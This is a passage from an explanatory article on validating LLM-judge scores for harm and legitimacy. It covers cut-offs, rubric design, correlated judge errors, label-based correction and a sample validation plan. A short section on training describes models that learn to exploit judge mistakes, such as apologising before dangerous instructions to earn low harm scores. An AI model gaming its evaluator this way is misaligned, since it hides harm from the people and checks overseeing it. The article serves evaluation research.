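| 4 | 96.1% | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 92.8% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 90.0% | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 91.7% | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The flawless judge's dependability is as low as 0.54, even though its decisions are always right. At pass marks of 4 and 5, Claude does better than the flawless judge on both statistics. The figures mostly reflect the answers and the checklist, because many answers scored close to the pass mark and ten checklist points are a small sample. This is useful for an examiner to know, but it doesn't show how often the judge's decisions are right.

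Claude's accuracy was lowest at a pass mark of 6, close to the answers' average score of 5.5. It misjudged only 4.7% of the individual checklist points, but so many answers were near the pass mark that 10% of the passes and fails were wrong. Its leniency raised the average score by about half a point.

Zhu's accuracy figures also leave out the 30 of 210 answers for which Claude's output was unusable. A system in real use has to handle those too, and if it marks them all as fails, accuracy at a pass mark of 5 drops from 92.8% to 85.2%.

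Zhu concludes that only correct labels, from people or from how the items were made, can show how often a pass or fail is right. The study used one model and answers to 13 questions, so its percentages wouldn't carry over to harm. The conclusion should still apply, because a reliability statistic calculated from one judge's scores can't show which scores are correct.

### Choosing the top score

Some systems have no fixed cut-off and act on whichever item scores highest. A chatbot might draft four replies, have a judge score them and send the one with the highest score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this on 5,000 chatbot prompts with four answers each. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its choices with reference scores that came with the data.

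Overall, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.47. But GPT-5 picked the best answer only 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its choices achieved 21% of the maximum possible improvement over random guessing.

The overall correlation was misleading because most of the variation in scores, 74% for GPT-5 and 81% for the reference, was between prompts. Some prompts led to poor answers from every model, and both GPT-5 and the reference gave those answers low scores. This agreement doesn't help in choosing among four answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27.

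Ties made the problem worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the available scores, and in 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt, it gave both answers the same score. Suppose that four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge scores them all the same. If the system then chooses at random, the expected quality is about 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best answer.

When GPT-5 compared two answers instead of scoring them, ties fell from 60% of pairs to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. The test set included some very easy pairs, which inflated both percentages. The gain still suggests that GPT-5 could detect many differences that its scores didn't show.

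This was a study of answer quality, but the same thing could easily happen with harm. Replies about suicide are generally riskier than replies about gardening, so a judge whose scores were based only on the topic would correlate fairly well with expert ratings of harm. But those scores would not help anyone choose the safest of four replies to a suicidal user.

The item with the top score also tends to have a score that is too high. In the example of 1,000 messages, about 18% of the gap between a message's score and the average is error, so messages that score 9 have an average true score of about 8.1. The more items there are, the further the top score is from the average and the larger its expected error.

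### Training on a score

Training a model to raise a score is a stronger form of selection, because the model can learn whatever produces high scores, including the judge's mistakes. Landesberg didn't test training. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI studied it using one model in place of human judges and a second model trained to imitate the first one's preferences. They optimised a chatbot's answers for the second model's score. At first both models' scores rose, but with further optimisation the first model's score fell while the second's kept rising.

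Some weaknesses of harm scores are known. An apology could sway some safety judges, so a chatbot trained to get low harm scores from them might learn to apologise before giving dangerous instructions. The average score would improve without the answers becoming safer. The earlier calculation would also stop working, because it assumed that the judge's errors were unrelated to the true scores. After this kind of training, the most dangerous remaining answers could be the ones that the judge underrates most.

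People can exploit a cut-off too. A scammer whose message gets blocked can reword it until one version passes. If the score varies from run to run, resending the same message may be enough. Suppose all of the error in the earlier example is new on each run. A message with a true score of 7.5 then gets past the cut-off 24% of the time, and sending it five times gives a 74% chance that it gets through at least once.

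### Three ways to set a cut-off

Examination boards usually ask experts to set a pass mark. In a method named after the psychologist William Angoff, each expert imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimates that candidate's chance of answering each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of these chances, averaged over the experts. This method can't be applied directly to a harm score, which has no separate questions, but two related methods can.

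In the contrasting groups method, experts who haven't seen the scores sort a sample of messages into those the platform should remove and those it should leave up. The platform then chooses the score that best separates the two groups. In the borderline group method, the experts pick out messages that only just deserve removal, and the platform uses the median score of those messages as the cut-off. If nine such messages score 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9, the cut-off is 7. The spread from 5 to 9 suggests that no cut-off will match the experts' decisions very closely.

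These methods don't require the experts to know what the model's 7 means. If the model scores everything two points too high, the experts' borderline messages will also score two points too high, and the cut-off will rise to match. But the cut-off applies only to that model and prompt, and it depends on who the experts are. Two panels with different views on insults would set different cut-offs, even if both applied the method correctly.

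Another approach starts from the costs of the two kinds of mistake. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, a platform should flag a message when:

chance that it deserves a flag > cost of a wrong flag ÷ (cost of a wrong flag + cost of a miss)

In the example, a message deserves a flag if its true score is above 7. A message that the model scores at exactly 7 has only a 20% chance of deserving one, because far more messages have true scores below 7 than above. A cut-off of 7 is therefore right if a miss is four times as bad as a wrong flag, since flagging is then worthwhile when the chance is at least 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. The cut-off should be about 7.7 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and about 6.4 if a miss is 20 times as bad.

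This separates two questions that a single number tends to merge: how harmful a message must be to deserve removal, and how sure the platform must be before it acts. It is hard to choose the penalty for each kind of error. In the Nigerian triage study, changing the penalties changed which model came first, and it is at least as hard to say how many wrongly deleted posts are as bad as one threat that gets through. Any cut-off implies a ratio between the two, even if the platform never chose one. Whoever chose 7 in the example acted as if the ratio were four to one, perhaps without knowing it.

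A third approach is to let the model decide only the clear cases and send a middle band to people. If the platform sent reviewers every message that scored between 6.5 and 7.5, they would read about 48 of the 1,000 messages and see about 16 of the 24 mistakes. With a band from 6 to 8, they would read about 106 messages and see about 22 of the mistakes. The wider band more than doubles the work for six more corrections, so the right width depends on how much work a review takes and how serious a mistake is.

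A band has two cut-offs instead of one, but they matter less. A message that deserves an 8.1 but scores 7.9 goes to a reviewer instead of being removed automatically, and the reviewer should still remove it. For borderline cases this seems the best of the three approaches, as long as there are enough reviewers. It can also be combined with the others, because reviewers still need a standard for what to remove.

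These figures assume that reviewers are always right, but they will make mistakes, particularly on cases that are hard for the model. Reviewers may also lean towards the model's score if they can see it. A band around the cut-off catches only small errors. If the model gives a politely worded death threat a 2, no reviewer will see it unless the platform also sends them a random sample of low-scoring messages.

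A judge can also mark the hard cases itself. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), judges check whether AI agents did more than their users had authorised. When a judge reports a violation, it can add a "tough call" flag if the action was close to the limit of what the user had authorised. This works even for yes-or-no verdicts, which have no middle band. But the judge has to recognise that a case is close, so it won't flag one that it confidently misreads.

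### Who is affected by the mistakes

A cut-off can turn a small bias into a large difference in treatment. Suppose that two groups of users write equally harmful messages, but the model scores messages in one group's dialect half a point out of ten too high. The table shows that the platform would wrongly flag 45 of every 1,000 messages from that group and 18 from the other, although an auditor might dismiss a half-point difference in average scores.

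By Messick's distinction, the extra flags would result from a faulty measure and would count against its validity. To tell a faulty measure from a real difference between the groups, the platform needs labels that don't depend on the model, including enough near the cut-off for each group.

The consequences also depend on what the platform does with a flag. If a flag only moves a message up a moderator's queue, the moderator loses some time to the 45 wrong flags, and the half-point bias may be tolerable. If a flag deletes the message, each wrong flag removes a message that should have stayed up. So the same scores can be good enough for ordering a queue but not for deleting messages.

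Platforms are also likely to hear more about messages they wrongly deleted than about harmful ones they missed. The author of a deleted message can appeal, but a missed message may go unreported, especially if its target is frightened or doesn't know about it. A platform that adjusts its cut-off in response to complaints could therefore keep raising it. In the example, raising the cut-off from 7 to 7.5 would reduce wrong flags from 18 to 6 but increase missed messages from 6 to 11. The platform would probably notice the drop in appeals, but it might not find out about the additional missed messages.

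## How can a score be improved and tested before it is used?

A platform that rarely learns which harmful messages it missed has to look for those errors before it relies on a score. It can also try to improve the score first, using four common remedies that fix different faults.

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting the rating into narrower questions | One number that mixes several qualities in unknown proportions | Anything the questions leave out, and a choice of weights |
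| Describing each point of the scale, with examples | Vague scores | Descriptions that people would dispute |
| Averaging over prompts or models | Accidents of wording and other random error | Errors that all the prompts or models share |
| Correcting with human labels | A wrong total for a large batch | Wrong scores for single items, and mistakes in the labels |

### Splitting one rating into several

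A judge that gives one overall score must weigh many considerations at once, and nobody can see how it weighed them. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot answers in Brazilian Portuguese, therefore uses separate yes-or-no criteria. It cites work in which breaking coarse criteria into finer ones made judges more accurate.

RAND, a US research organisation, got less encouraging results. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of grading text with a rubric. The first and simplest puts the original rubric in a single prompt. In the second, a model breaks the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and a program combines their scores using weights fitted to artificial examples. In the third, a model rewrites the rubric in more detail. The fourth uses software to search for the prompt with the smallest error on artificial examples, and the fifth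 checks separately for each item that a good answer should contain.

One of the four test sets was HarmBench, in which three people had judged whether each of 596 answers was harmful. The researchers added up the three verdicts to get a score from 0 to 3. The table shows each model's average error as a share of that scale. The fifth method isn't in the table because the researchers used it only on biology tasks.

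| Model | Single rubric | Split criteria | Rewritten rubric | Optimised prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.436 | 0.116 |
| GPT-4o | 0.105 | 0.196 | 0.524 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.146 | 0.251 | 0.437 | 0.149 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.133 | 0.387 | 0.437 | 0.153 |

The single rubric had the lowest error for every model, and splitting it into subcriteria multiplied the error by 1.7 to 2.9. This may be because people often agree that an answer is plainly harmful or harmless, while a weighted sum of subcriteria tends to land in between. The rewritten rubric gave four of the five models almost exactly the same error, so it probably failed in the same way each time, for example by pushing most answers towards one score. This result is evidence against that rubric more than against detailed rubrics in general.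 On student essays, GPT-4.1's error was nearly the same with the single, split and rewritten rubrics (0.134, 0.136 and 0.131).

Checking items separately sometimes helped weaker models. On 48 biology answers, it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155 but raised GPT-4.1's from 0.120 to 0.144, though that increase could be due to chance. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default, which seems a sensible starting point, although they tested no recent models.

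If a developer does split a rating into several questions, it usually helps to ask each one in a separate prompt. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer yes-or-no questions about whether a response followed its instructions. Agreement with people, measured by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.464 with separate prompts and 0.167 when one prompt contained all the questions, partly because the model was then heavily biased towards answering "yes". A single overall rating reached 0.536, but the researchers compared it with a different set of human ratings.

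Accuracy also depends on which text the model splits into parts. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had models decide whether a reference text fully supported an answer. In one test set, half the answers left out part of the reference. GPT-4.1 was right 72% of the time when it judged each answer as a whole and 56.5% when it split the answer into claims and checked each one. When it instead split the reference and checked whether the answer covered each part, it was right 93% of the time.

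Every claim in an incomplete answer can be true, so checking the claims doesn't reveal what is missing. A harm judge could likewise miss that a reply about a painkiller omits the overdose warning, if every statement in the reply is true. Zhang made the incomplete answers by removing half the reference material, which suits the third method almost perfectly. On 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand to a looser standard, splitting the answer did slightly better than judging it whole.

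### Describing the points of the scale

Examples and background information can also make a rubric clearer. When Huynh and colleagues added both to a rubric for word choice in essays, GPT-4o's agreement with people rose from 0.452 to 0.554, but Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 0.547 to 0.507. A developer therefore has to test such additions on the model that will do the scoring.

A clearer rubric can make models agree more with one another without making them agree more with people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, apply rubrics to three test sets. They found the parts of each rubric on which the models disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite only those parts, adding examples where it could. On news summaries, the models' agreement with one another rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, but their agreement with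 experts didn't detectably change (−0.007 on Kendall's tau).

Rewriting randomly chosen parts that had caused less disagreement barely affected agreement among the judges, so the choice of parts mattered. The summaries came from SummEval, whose human ratings are doubtful, but the rewriting also failed to bring the judges closer to physicians' labels on medical conversations. When models disagree about what "serious harm" means, rewriting the definition can lead them all to a reading that the people affected would reject.

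People often discover what they mean by a score only after they see it applied. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from disaster triage, where 4 is the most severe level. GPT-4.1 gave a 4 both to a child who was not breathing and had no pulse and to a child with a pulse who was making eye contact but bleeding from the ears. A clinician gave the second child a 2. In a study of 12 practitioners, most worked out their criteria gradually as they looked at scores like these.

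Chopra and colleagues built a system that compares items, derives scoring rules from the comparisons and lets the user correct the rules. It also tracks how well the scores match items that the user has scored by hand. This is a good way to write a rubric, but a user who keeps adjusting the rules until they fit the hand-scored items needs new items for a fair test.

### Averaging, and the errors that models share

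Averaging helps when errors differ. Suppose each model's error has one part that all the models share and another part of its own. If the models' own errors are unrelated and equally large:

variance of the average's error = shared variance + (own variance ÷ number of models)

Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. The table compares unrelated errors with errors that have a correlation of 0.6, assuming that each model's error has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, as in the earlier example of 1,000 messages.

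| Number of models | Typical error, unrelated | Typical error, correlation of 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

If every model also scores half a point too high, the average of any number of them will too.

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for current models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose between responses in 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from safety research. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.60. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

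effective number = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation)

For three judges this is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.60), or about 1.4. The majority vote was right on 68% of pairs, slightly below the three judges' average accuracy of 71%. Using models from different companies didn't help much. On another test set, errors correlated at 0.42 between models from different companies and at 0.40 among three Gemini models.

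Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels. If a label is wrong and all three judges are right, the calculation counts three matching errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the labels hardly changed the correlation for ten weaker judges. This result is less reassuring for strong judges, because wrong labels would account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

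In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, a non-normative question, on items with labels from 100 people each. The nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected for the majority if the models' errors had been unrelated. Giving more weight to better judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority's actual and expected accuracy. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items.

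*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested panels of several judges on seven sets of graded answers, using the median of the judges' scores as the panel's score. No panel clearly beat its most accurate member on any set.

Averaging scores over several prompts only reduces errors caused by how a particular prompt is worded. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that a combination of prompts caught more toxic comments, with fewer false alarms, than either of two single prompts. But if a model misses a polite threat however the prompt is worded, averaging its scores won't help.

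### Correcting a rate with human labels

Human labels can reveal errors that the panel shares because they come from outside it. Suppose a model flags 3,000 of 10,000 messages (30%) as harmful. To estimate how many are actually harmful, a platform has people label another 400 messages picked at random from the same source.

| | People: harmful | People: harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
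| **Model: harmful** | 54 | 68 | 122 |
| **Model: harmless** | 6 | 272 | 278 |
| **Total** | 60 | 340 | 400 |

The model missed 6 of the 60 harmful messages, a miss rate of 10%. It flagged 68 of the 340 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 20%. If h is the true share of harmful messages among the 10,000, the model should flag 90% of that share and 20% of the rest:

0.30 = 0.90 × h + 0.20 × (1 − h)

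Solving for h gives a general formula:

corrected rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (0.30 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.10 − 0.20) = 0.10 ÷ 0.70, or 14.3%. So about 1,430 of the messages are harmful, less than half the number the model flagged. The correction doesn't show which ones they are.

The correction assumes that the model does better than chance, because otherwise the denominator is zero or negative. It also assumes that the error rates are the same in the labelled sample as in the full batch, which requires the same model and prompt and similar messages. If the false-alarm rate in the batch were 25%, the true share would be 7.7%, about half the corrected figure.

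The labels must also be right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that when human labellers make mistakes, the estimated error rates describe the model's agreement with them rather than its accuracy. If the labellers don't count humiliation as harm, the corrected rate won't include it.

The 400 labels alone give an estimate of 60 ÷ 400, or 15%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that the corrected rate is more precise than the labels alone only for some combinations of error rates and true rates. In this example, it is not more precise.

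| Estimate | Share harmful | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's flags, uncorrected | 30.0% | 0.5 points |
| 400 human labels alone | 15.0% | 1.8 points |
| Formula above | 14.3% | 2.8 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered estimate | 14.8% | 1.5 points |

The uncorrected figure looks the most precise and is the only one that is badly wrong. The last row uses a method called prediction-powered inference. It starts from the human figure and adjusts it according to whether the model flags more of the full batch than of the labelled sample:

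estimate = human rate + weight × (share flagged in the batch − share flagged in the sample)

The weight depends on how closely the model's verdicts track people's, and here it is about 0.4. The estimate is 0.15 + 0.4 × (0.30 − 0.305), or 14.8%. The model's 10,000 verdicts improve precision about as much as 160 more human labels would.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the untuned version of this method is more precise than the error-rate formula in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. They also tested both methods on people's choices between chatbots, with labels for a tenth of roughly 400 to 500 comparisons. The formula's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which makes them nearly useless, while the tuned method's were 27 to 30 points wide.

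The same approach works for averages on a rating scale. Chen and colleagues replace each model score with the average human rating of the items given that score, then adjust for any error that remains in the labelled sample. This doesn't require the model's scores to be evenly spaced, though averaging the human ratings still treats those ratings as evenly spaced.

The older formula's one advantage is that a developer can reuse the error rates on a new batch without new labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing them can make a comparison less accurate. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions, but a judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

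The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so no single pair of error rates suited both. A platform comparing harm in two communities would run the same risk if it labelled messages from only one. Fiedler recommends reporting the formula's denominator for each group, because when it is near zero, a small mistake in the error rates causes a large one in the result.

Sometimes a developer needs to know only whether a rate is below a limit. Feng and colleagues calculate the share of messages the model would flag if the rate were exactly at the limit, then lower that share to allow for uncertainty in the error rates. If the limit in the example were 20% harmful messages, the model would flag 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.80, or 34%, at that limit. Allowing for uncertainty, with the usual 5% risk of a wrong pass, lowers this to about 30.8%, so a flagged share of 30% just passes.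 They tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and safety data, but acknowledge that it doesn't yet deal with labels on which people disagree.

### A validation plan for a legitimacy score

The plan below is an example with invented results, and its limits should be stricter or looser depending on the stakes. Suppose an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about local councils, wants to find improper decisions among 6,000 a year. A model will read a summary of each decision and score the decision's legitimacy from 1 to 7. Staff will review every decision that scores 3 or lower.

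The ombudsman first defines legitimacy. Here, a decision is legitimate if the council had the legal power to make it and followed the published rules, whether or not the decision was wise or the public accepted it. Five people who know the rules then apply this definition to 30 decisions and discuss their differences. If they still disagree about what the definition requires, the project stops, because a model's scores can't settle that.

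The ombudsman then writes the questions. Did the law give the council this power? Did it give the required notice? Could residents object before the vote? Did anyone with a financial interest take part? The model answers each question in a separate prompt with "yes", "no" or "not stated". It also gives an overall score, with 7 for a decision that met every rule, 4 for a minor breach that couldn't have changed the outcome and 1 for a decision the council had no power to make. The ombudsman keeps either the answers or the overall score, whichever better matches people's ratings. If the answer is "not stated" for a large share of decisions, the summaries don't contain enough information to score, and a better prompt won't help.

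The ombudsman picks 500 decisions at random, uses 200 to develop the prompt and sets the other 300 aside. Four lawyers, four council officers and four residents rate each decision without seeing the model's score. The lawyers decide by majority whether a council broke the rules. The other groups' ratings help show whether the definition of legitimacy leaves out something important. If residents rate decisions about their own neighbourhoods two points lower than the lawyers do, they may know facts that the summaries omit, or they may mean something else by legitimacy. The ombudsman should stop using the score if the lawyers can't agree, for example if their intraclass correlation for absolute agreement is below 0.5, because the model would have no stable standard to match.

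The model then scores the 200 development decisions several times with the same prompt and with five rewordings of it. If 4% of decisions cross the line between 3 and 4 from one repeat to the next, and 6% cross it after a rewording, the wording adds little to the ordinary variation. If 20% crossed it after a rewording, the wording would largely determine which borderline decisions staff see, and the ombudsman should stop and revise the prompt.

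Repeatable scores may still follow the wrong quality, so the ombudsman also needs pairs of summaries that differ in one respect.

| What changes | Original | Edited version | Score should |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy | The council gave the required 28 days' notice. | The council gave 3 of the required 28 days' notice. | Fall |
| Popularity | Most residents supported the closure. | Most residents opposed the closure. | Stay the same |
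| Phrasing | The council voted to close the road. | Councillors approved the road's closure. | Stay the same |

People who don't know which version in each pair is the original check that the edit changes only what it should. If the score doesn't drop as it should in the legitimacy pairs, and this happens in more than about one in ten of them, the model is missing breaches that a careful reader would notice, and the score isn't ready to use.

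Popularity needs a closer check, because it is the quality most easily confused with legitimacy. A correlation between the two in real decisions wouldn't prove much, since councils that break the rules may also annoy residents. The ombudsman therefore writes summaries that combine them in all four ways. Suppose the average scores are:

| | Popular | Unpopular |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the rules | 6.4 | 5.2 |
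| Broke the rules | 3.4 | 2.1 |

Breaking the rules lowers the score by about three points and unpopularity lowers it by just over one, so the score depends mostly on legitimacy. But popular decisions that broke the rules average 3.4, which means many would escape review. The ombudsman should therefore not use the score, at least until after removing mentions of public reaction from the summaries and repeating the test.

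A second rubric, written independently for the same definition, provides another check because its scores should agree with the first rubric's. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), a study of an AI assistant's hints, reports a correlation of only 0.127 between two rubrics meant to measure the same quality, although a judge's repeated scores correlated at 0.672. If two legitimacy rubrics agreed that little, at least one would be measuring something else, and the ombudsman should find out which before going further.

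The ombudsman waits until then to test the cut-off of 3 on the 300 decisions set aside. Suppose the lawyers found that 45 of them broke the rules. The model sends 41 of these to staff and misses 4, and it also sends 38 of the 255 proper decisions. At these rates, the model would send staff about 1,580 of 6,000 decisions and miss about 80 breaches. But 4 misses out of 45 is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 4% to 21%, so if the ombudsman can tolerate no more than 15%, the score hasn't passed yet. With 16 misses out of 180, the range would be about 6% to 14%, which is within the limit, but the lawyers would have to label about 1,200 random decisions to find 180 breaches. The score isn't suitable for this job if every cut-off either misses too many breaches or sends staff more decisions than they can read.

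Every new version of the model has to repeat these tests, including the final test, because its error rates can differ even if its average score is the same. The ombudsman also adds newly labelled decisions each year, since the rules change and developers may gradually tune the prompt to the old test set. The old version stays in use until the new one passes. If the provider withdraws the old version before then, staff go back to choosing decisions without a score.
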